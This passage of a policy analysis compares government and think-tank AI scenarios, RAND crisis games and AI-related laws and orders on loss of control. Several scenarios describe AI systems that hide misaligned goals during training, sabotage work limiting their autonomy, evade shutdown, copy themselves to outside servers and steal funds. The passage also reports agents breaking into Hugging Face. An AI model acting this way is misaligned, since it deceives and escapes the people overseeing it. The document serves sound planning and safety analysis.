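4. Test every outcome against every other and discard combinations that are implausible or incoherent. This left 13.
5. Ask experts to vote for the most diverse and informative set. They chose five.

The fourth step, which futures researchers call morphological analysis, saves a lot of work. If a team decides that highly capable AI could not go with low use, it can drop all eight of the 32 combinations that contain that pair. But this means a single doubtful judgement can remove a quarter of the possible futures, and three or four such judgements would be enough to remove most of the 19 that the British team dropped.

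The experts voted for a varied set of five scenarios, not the five most likely. The team also left out largely favourable scenarios because it wanted each one to contain problems for policymakers to solve. When a research company showed the scenarios to members of the public, they put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. Their responses may partly reflect the lack of largely favourable scenarios.

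GO-Science identified three kinds of action that would help in all five scenarios: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching more people to use AI safely, and working more closely with other countries. These actions are sensible but modest, and only international cooperation has much bearing on a system that resists control.

### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the team replaced the set. It split job losses from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it, and this brought the number of uncertainties to six. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

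| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each score is a position within the range the team considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 can still be a large change from today. At a capability score of 1, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. By contrast, in AI Disappoints, the mildest of the 2023 scenarios, systems had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. The scores are also rough, and an annex to the 2026 report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

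Six uncertainties with two extremes each would make 64 combinations, but the Government Office for Science does not describe a new round of elimination and voting. The team rewrote the old scenarios, merged two to make Take-Off, and added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. Most of the current scenarios therefore still depend on choices experts made in 2023.

In the Slow Burn scenario, shortages of chips and good data hold AI back after 2028, a fall in AI share prices hurts the economy for a while, and most of the jobs lost are junior ones. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which helps both businesses and criminals. Operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown, so even an official who doubts that superintelligence is coming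 would have a reason to prepare for loss of control.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same AI, which matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, companies keep people involved in most tasks and use AI to produce more, so unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and employers replace much of their office staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and consumers cut their spending so much that Britain loses almost all the growth AI should have brought. How companies use AI could matter as much to an employment ministry as how capable it becomes.

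### Take-Off

Take-Off begins in 2029, when the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These systems are close to superintelligent, but they far outperform experts only in certain fields, such as software, AI research and cybersecurity. They learn continuously, rarely make mistakes and can pursue a goal for any length of time. They reached this level because AI took over AI research and set off a rapid series of improvements. The team assumes this feedback rather than modelling it, so Take-Off can't be used to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

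During training, the leading system picks up a goal of resisting human control, and its operators don't notice. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each repair seems to work, and nobody can follow the system's reasoning well enough to check. The United States is in an arms race with China, so the people in charge dismiss the warnings and let the system run critical infrastructure.

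By then the leading American companies have partnered with their government. Britain and other close allies get limited access to the newest systems several months late, and the public waits several more months. China has nationalised its AI industry. Relations between the two powers are as tense as in the Cold War, and Britain has lost much of its influence.

In one scenario, the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. Only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, often on lower pay. Growth continues because the owners of capital spend heavily on luxuries and invest in more AI. In Transformation Economy, similar job losses nearly wipe out growth, mainly because too little of the profit is spent in Britain. The team assumes a different level of spending in each scenario, and a finance ministry would need a model to find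 out which is more realistic.

The growth is surprisingly modest. If the team means Britain's own boom in the 1950s and 1960s, that was about 3 percent a year. In Augmented Growth, where AI is much less capable, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, which is also almost 3 percent a year. The Anthropic Institute's extreme case reaches 15 percent. The team expects growth after Take-Off to reach unprecedented levels in the 2030s, so the two years of superhuman AI before 2031 may be too short for the effects to build up.

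Extinction comes up only in a short outlook to 2040. The AI might use cyberattacks, dangerous science or its influence over powerful people to keep or extend its power, and "in the most extreme case, this could pose an existential threat." The team doesn't describe how. *Future risks of frontier AI*, GO-Science's companion paper to the first scenarios, had listed some requirements for an existential threat, including that AI outpaces safety measures and gains control over critical systems. Both of these have happened by the end of Take-Off.

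Stopping there is useful for planning because officials can still ask what they would do. But Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability above 3, and it has the lowest possible score for security. In 2023, one scenario combined a capability of 5 with a safety score of 4. The current set has no such scenario, so a department cannot use it to test plans for superintelligence that obeys its owners. That future would raise its own hard questions, such as who gives the orders and who receives the profits.

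The scenarios also leave out very capable AI that few people use. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this could occur, especially if access is tightly restricted. For example, a company could keep a superintelligent system for its own research, and the public might not know that it existed.

### How departments use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises:

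- **Backcasting** starts from a future that the government wants in 2030 and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Officials separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence.
- **Stress testing** takes an existing policy through all five scenarios to find out where it fails, who gains or loses, and which changes would help in more than one of them.
- **Testing for shocks** asks what happens if a policy fails, a trend stops or something unexpected occurs. One suggested shock is that the safety checks agreed between government and AI companies fail, because nobody can test a general system in every use.

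Suppose a health ministry plans to train fewer radiologists because AI will read most scans. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI is less reliable than the ministry hoped and hospitals run short of staff. In Augmented Growth, each radiologist handles more patients, but hospitals still want a person to check the results. In Transformation Economy, the plan saves money but leaves hospitals dependent on two foreign suppliers. In Take-Off, doctors approve recommendations they no longer understand, from a system that may have its own aims. Keeping enough trained staff to run the service without AI would help in every case, and the ministry can compare the cost of doing so with the savings it expected.

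The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It assumed high AI capability, because it thought the important question was how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI. It also redefined four other uncertainties for its own field. For example, it defined access as whether the health and care system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and it broadened cooperation to include whether Britain builds its own systems or buys them.

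The department kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and extended each further into the future. It compared their effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and revised the scenarios in response. The published case study describes this procedure but gives none of the department's conclusions, so it shows that officials can adapt the scenarios, but not whether doing so improved a decision.

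The department assumed high capability and dropped both scenarios in which AI progress slows. This is a weakness, because a plan that depends on capable AI most needs testing against a future in which AI falls short of expectations. The three remaining scenarios also differ widely in how capable AI becomes. A hospital's methods for supervising AI that matches an average person might not work with AI that outperforms every specialist.

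Some governments have gone beyond written scenarios by bringing people together to work through how they would respond to a crisis, as in RAND's crisis games and the Canadian workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### Whether to leave out probabilities

There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. They can overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so nobody could say in 2030 that exactly one had come true. If the scenarios had probabilities, officials would also be tempted to plan for the most likely one and forget the others, when the aim is to find policies that work in several. And the chance of Take-Off depends partly on what governments do to prevent it.

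But officials still have to decide how much weight to give each scenario. The health department dropped the two slowest from its exercise, which in effect gave them no weight. Someone who reads all five might assume that each has a one-in-five chance, which many forecasters would consider far too high for Take-Off. Stating the weights would let others challenge them.

A compromise would be to give probabilities for capability alone. By 2030, AI might outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks, match most people at most tasks, or outperform experts at virtually all of them. These outcomes exclude each other, except in some borderline cases, so forecasters could assign each a probability and check it later.

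In the 2023 companion paper, the team found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. The 2026 findings include the possibility of existential harm without any comparable indication of likelihood, so a minister can't tell from them whether expert opinion has changed.

### A missing government and a short horizon

The British scenarios all leave out the British government's response, but they include actions by other governments. The US takes control of AI systems, China nationalises companies, and allies negotiate. The omission contradicts at least one scenario, Augmented Growth, in which the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, has agreed on safety standards. Britain could hardly have joined that agreement without a policy of its own. Officials who use Augmented Growth as a baseline may therefore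 take for granted an agreement that Britain would first have to help negotiate.

The scenarios' 2030 horizon matters more for superintelligence than for any other topic they cover. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2042. Anyone who agrees with them will think superintelligence arrives far too early in Take-Off, and will find only hints of it in the other scenarios. The outlook for Transformation Economy includes a sudden jump after 2030 to AI far beyond human experts, and the outlook for Slow Burn includes the risk that a long lull leaves institutions unprepared for a breakthrough. Departments that buy ships or train doctors must plan decades ahead, so they need a full scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2035 or 2040.

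To people who expect rapid progress, the team's evidence looks out of date. The Government Office for Science says that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But it also says that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which would mean doubling about every three months. The first date is probably a slip, since GPT-4, which could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, came out in March 2023. Counting from then, each doubling took a little under five months. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 is just over four months.

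If a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 doubled every seven months, it would reach about 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of work, by the start of 2030. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of work. In the two scenarios where progress merely continues, AI completes projects of "a month or longer". That looks like a conservative estimate for software even at the slower rate.

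These projections have the same limits as METR's time horizon, and the team says it did not base its scenarios on any single benchmark. A faster doubling time makes the middle scenarios a doubtful guide to what continued progress would look like, at least in programming and cybersecurity, but it does not make Take-Off likely.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* has five main stories, each with two endings.

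| Scenario | Endings | How far AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Useful but narrow systems, with no AGI |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | Agents that manage projects of several hours but need frequent guidance |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Superhuman programmers, then AI that matches or exceeds human scientists, under government restrictions |
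| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world | Professional-level programming and military planning, with superhuman AI expected soon |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Superintelligence, in endings that run to 2032 |

Unlike the British scenarios, CFG's Take-off shows how superintelligence could turn out either well or badly. In one ending, self-improving AI brings abundance, and machines take over much of government. In the other, the systems have only pretended to serve people and quietly reshape the world for their own purposes. Planners can use the two endings to ask which decisions before superintelligence would make the better one more likely.

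The two teams also differ on growth. In Licensed utopia, where companies need a licence to build the most advanced AI, the world economy grows by 7 percent a year, more than twice the rate of Britain's post-war boom. CFG does not class the AI behind this growth as superintelligent.

CFG started with 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most for decisions and depended least on one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team ruled out combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that were implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into about ten stories. It consulted 20 experts and invited nobody with a direct link to the AI industry. Like the British team, it considered giving likelihoods but decided against it.

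CFG explains why it removed some futures. It cut those in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy without AI first automating AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a top security priority without that acceleration. The British team kept a very similar future, Open Frontier, in which AI never fully automates its own development, yet the world divides into American and Chinese blocs, states attack each other's computers, and a conflict in East Asia cuts off the supply of chips. The two teams used nearly the same method but reached opposite judgements about what is plausible. Governments already treat AI as a security matter, which favours the British judgement.

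CFG also attaches numbers to its scenarios, including projected scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. In most of the fast scenarios AI stays below about 1.7, the score at which CFG expects the test to stop being informative. It goes higher only in Take-off. The team calls these figures illustrations, but they give officials a measure to track. The British team instead tells departments to work out for themselves how to recognize which future is approaching.

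In both sets of scenarios, much depends on how people react to a serious accident. In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers late in 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, before people shut it down. The public is alarmed, and governments start to cooperate on safety. Accidents have the same effect in Augmented Growth, but in the British Take-Off people explain them away. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a year before the fictional escape in CFG's scenario. Governments could decide in advance who must report such incidents and which kinds would halt the use of a system.

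In both Take-Off stories, AI learns during training to look obedient while it develops other goals. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised both teams. CFG also consulted Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, whose forecasts and models of rapid progress have shaped much of the debate. The two stories are best treated as the work of one group of researchers who influence each other, so planners would need an independent check from elsewhere.

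## What crisis games with officials have shown

The British scenarios are written for officials to test policies against. In a crisis game, players have about two hours to decide what to tell the president. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of these games called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 games and more than 1,400 hours of players' time by October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

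### How a "Day After AGI" game runs

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain why RAND chose games. They doubt that the American government will settle most of its AI policy in advance, and expect it to make policy in response to crises. A game lets people find out beforehand what they would need. It usually runs as follows:

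1. Ten to 16 players take the roles of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments meet. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate whoever holds the job.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports and public information. Anything the briefing doesn't mention is the same as today.
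3. Players ask questions, debate options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.
4. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. Players hear another briefing, give new advice and reconsider what they said before.

Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done to prevent it. Notetakers record the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the prepared response plans ("playbooks") they wanted to follow. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different groups.

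In the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

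Either claim could be wrong. China might miss its deadline, and a company asking for help has a reason to exaggerate. Players agreed that the government needs to understand advanced AI well enough to check such claims at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies as the technology becomes more powerful. Many favoured investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. A government that did all this before checking the company's claim could end up giving money and sensitive data to a company whose AI only does well on benchmarks.

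Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. The two policies conflict because measures that help American companies pull ahead could also make China more likely to escalate.

Much of the advice depended on what each player meant by AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought the government had. Someone who means a system that matches ordinary office workers may see months or years for consultation, while someone who means one that can take over AI research may expect its owner's lead to grow every week. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

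No one could settle that question in two hours. Whether a lead would last depends partly on whether progress accelerates once AI does the research, which is uncertain. But a government could decide beforehand which tests a company must pass before its claim triggers an emergency response, so that ministers would at least be arguing about the same system.

### When nobody knows who attacked

The Robot Insurgency games begin with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players don't know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

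| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

Players asked for better ways to identify an attacker, which was predictable because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. The games were more useful for showing that the response to an attack by China is incompatible with the response to a rogue AI. A government that mobilised against China and then discovered a rogue AI would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed. Players in all four games therefore wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

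They also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. Many wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones, or whether the government could do it. Private companies own most of these machines, and some manufacturers are abroad. In two games, players couldn't agree on whether to encourage the public to disable dangerous machines themselves, since people might destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

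The attack on Hugging Face suggests that attribution is a real problem. If the OpenAI staff running the test missed the attack, a government watching from outside would have known even less.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign influence and to decide on a response in time. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. The United States also lacked ways to identify the attacker and respond jointly with its allies.

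To address the gaps that players found, RAND recommends faster information sharing between agencies, a clearly designated leader for campaigns that cross state lines, and joint attribution with allies. It also recommends that the government learn more about advanced AI systems and agree in advance with AI companies on how to work together.

RAND's advice on public trust rests on weaker evidence. Players concluded that foreign propaganda works mainly because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. That may be true, but former officials, academics and law students playing cabinet members can't show how the public would react. Surveys and studies of real influence campaigns would test this better. The remedies RAND recommends, including retraining workers and teaching people about AI, could still be worthwhile for other reasons.

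### Larger sets of games

RAND also combined 26 games about a loss of control over AI, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Each used one of five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, or Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. Players faced a period when technical control, economic stability and public confidence in institutions might all collapse. They considered what to prepare beforehand, which decisions would matter most once the crisis began, and which plans they would need to get through it. The range of scenarios reflects how many organisations a loss of control could involve, since security agencies would need others to maintain power supplies and keep shops open.

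RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also includes the Business and Civil Society scenario. It covers another set of 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Some games may belong to both sets, so the two sets should not count as 52 independent pieces of evidence.

In nearly all the economic games, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than unemployment systems and retraining programmes could respond. They also worried that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. RAND recommends that Congress approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect once job losses cross a set threshold. This would clarify authority before the crisis, but someone would still have to choose the threshold and decide which job losses AI had caused.

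The problem of information also came up in the economic games. RAND wants the government to evaluate advanced AI itself instead of relying on what companies report. Players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency asked for much the same ability, though they faced very different crises. This ability has some of the best support of anything on the players' lists because its usefulness doesn't depend on any one scenario happening.

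### How much the games can prove

A game can provide good evidence that a plan is missing. If a former deputy secretary asks for the plan to shut down compromised infrastructure and nobody at the table knows of one, that is worth investigating, even though a secret plan may exist. It takes much more evidence to show that a new plan would work. Players can ask for any capability without having to fund it, and the designers write both turns in advance, so the second turn is much the same however good the players' advice was in the first.

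Smith and colleagues suggest that future games could give groups of players the ability to identify an attacker quickly, or a ready-made response plan to criticise. If those groups still could not agree on what to do, better attribution alone would not solve the problem. Comparing groups this way would work best if they had similar members, since former cabinet officials may behave differently from junior analysts.

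The games also don't measure how likely a crisis is. Every group in Robot Insurgency faced a rogue AI because RAND wrote one into the scenario. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. But repeatedly rehearsing an event can make it feel more likely, and officials who have played the game may later give the risk of a rogue AI more weight than the evidence supports. The choice of crisis also affects what they prepare for. A department that only rehearses sudden attacks could overlook a slow loss of jobs, or a future in which AI falls short of expectations and the government has spent too much on it.

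*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game from designers outside RAND. It concludes that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies and countries are hard to align. Players in RAND's games raised all three concerns, which makes it less likely that the concerns come only from the way RAND writes its crises. However, both teams set out to explore dangerous futures.

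### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the exercise used five scenarios out of 30 possible combinations of five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers.

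| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely more capable than today's, but easier to control | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
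| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that obey their owners | War between their owners | Cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that obeys its owner | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone building one |

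The exercise focused on the extreme scenarios because Cass-Beggs and da Mota considered them more challenging and more neglected. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower include superintelligence that obeys its owners, which the British scenarios do not. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

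They left out a scenario in which AI stays at the level of AGI, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. Many researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected a much longer gap between the two. A long gap would give governments far more time to act, so it should have had its own scenario.

For Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a strong democracy might not stop a leader who controlled both the army and a superintelligence. They suggest putting the system under an international body that includes rival military powers, each able to retaliate if another tried to seize the system. The proposal is meant to prevent tyranny, but the rivals would have to agree on what the system should do, and a small international group might still take control of the body.

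Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would probably be too late to stop a superintelligence that had escaped control, so they put prevention first and treat emergency plans as a last resort. RAND's players, whose scenario was set only 12 to 18 months ahead, concentrated instead on responding to rogue AI. Both could be right, since a government might be able to contain a rogue system of modest ability but not a superintelligent one.

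The overall conclusion is that governments should prepare for every scenario, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plans. That is a good argument for planning, which takes few resources, but a much weaker one for their most ambitious recommendation, that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Such a ban could sacrifice a great deal of growth and medical progress, so a government would also need to know how much the ban would reduce the danger.

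The conclusion is also weak evidence of what Canadian officials think. Participants received the scenarios in a background paper before they arrived. They could comment on a draft of the report, but its final contents do not necessarily reflect their views.

### What the companies are rehearsing

AI companies run exercises of their own. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from October, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

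Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major incident within six to 12 months. These are informal opinions from unnamed people, and running an exercise does not make them more reliable. But the insiders' companies have information that outsiders lack, including how their unreleased systems behave in tests.

The companies' planning focuses mainly on Congress. According to Axios, they are trying to educate its members now because they see no chance of regulation passing at present and want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly, but think this will be difficult because so much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and people can already download many capable models. Members of Congress will need technical advice in such a crisis, and much of it will come from the companies whose systems may have caused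 the crisis, unless the government has built the independent expertise that RAND's players kept asking for.

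## What governments have put into law, risk registers and defence planning

Governments have written down some of the plans and powers that players in RAND's crisis games asked for. A document's usefulness in a crisis depends largely on whether it gives a particular official or agency money, staff or legal power, and a deadline. Several official documents mention that people could lose control of AI but include no measures to deal with it.

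### Documents that only name the danger

*Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, lists "runaway AI" in a short passage on existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It describes such events as hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. Elsewhere the report mostly predicts that AI will improve healthcare, transport and education. None of its five scenarios for 2040 involves superintelligence, and the report assigns no tasks to any agency. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it was closing the group that wrote the series.

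Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, rates emergencies such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks by likelihood and impact. It looks two years ahead for attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural disasters. The 2023 edition put AI in a separate category of chronic risks, which cause harm gradually, and gave disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of what AI could cause. In 2025 the government moved this category into a new *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, including AI. Loss of control over AI doesn't fit well in either document. It could happen suddenly, unlike a chronic risk, but an official who expects it around 2040 would leave it out of a five-year assessment.

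The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding but vaguer. It commits the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks but does not describe a system that escapes control.

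The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to a shared international assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. By design, it recommends no policies. It describes three plausible paths to 2030 without choosing between them. AI progress could slow or plateau because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply because AI starts to accelerate AI research. The report finds that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control, though they are improving at some of these, such as working without supervision. That judgement is already somewhat dated, because the report came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

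### What American law requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, goes further. It gives the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency three main tasks:

- Report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years, on catastrophic and existential risks, with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years.
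- Write a strategy for meeting the public's basic needs after a catastrophe.
- Test that strategy in a national exercise.

The Act covers "emerging technologies" in general rather than AI specifically, along with nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. RAND wrote the assessment for the department and chose AI as the technology to examine. The assessment came out in October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline. It treats AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and stresses how uncertain the risk is. The next report is not due until the 2030s, which is far too long an interval for AI, though sensible for asteroids. At the four-month doubling time implied by METR's figures, the length of task AI can complete would double about 30 times in ten years.

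The defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year is the clearest case of a national law that gives officials work on AGI. It orders the Department of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led jointly by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to:

- develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than anything that now exists;
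- study which technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess how far rival countries have got towards it;
- work out how the department would oversee such systems.

The department had until 1 April 2026 to create the committee, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of 2027. Its seniority is a strength, because the deputy secretary can change what the department buys. But its remit covers only the department's own use of AI and the threat from adversaries, so it has no authority over an American company whose system escapes during a test.

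A presidential memorandum from June 2026 deals more directly with control. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command". This instruction is binding, but it covers weapons and not the general-purpose systems that companies build. The memorandum's main purpose is speed, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to get the military and intelligence agencies to use advanced AI sooner while protecting it from foreign theft.

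### Testing that companies can refuse

Three days before that memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced AI systems. O'Brien (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Most of the order's early deadlines concern ordinary computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a deadline of 2 July for agencies to prioritise protecting military and national security networks.

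Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by 1 August, as the order required. Semafor reported that reviews would be voluntary and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. A secret test might be harder for developers to game, but outsiders could not tell whether it covers loss of control.

Britain has run voluntary tests for longer. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute's own technical staff test leading models, often before release, and study whether AI systems could evade human control. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that started with £15 million. Of the British bodies and documents discussed here, the institute does the most about loss of control, because it has people and money assigned to the problem.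 But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. If a test went badly, the institute would have to persuade the company or ask ministers to act, and ministers have no AI law written for the purpose.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order issued on 29 September, directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, or by 28 November. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions of AI stay the same for now. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make companies use the term as well. The commission would probably need a formal rule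 to do so and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

The change makes American documents harder to interpret, because an office with "super intelligence" in its name may deal only with chatbots and fraud. One example is the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced in November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its duties, which include coordinating investigations, setting enforcement priorities and preventing misuse by foreign states and criminals. The task force has real powers over people who misuse AI, but those powers would do little about a system that nobody controls.

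The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has a broader task. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

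At its first meeting the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's leaders also told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they attached no penalty, and no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

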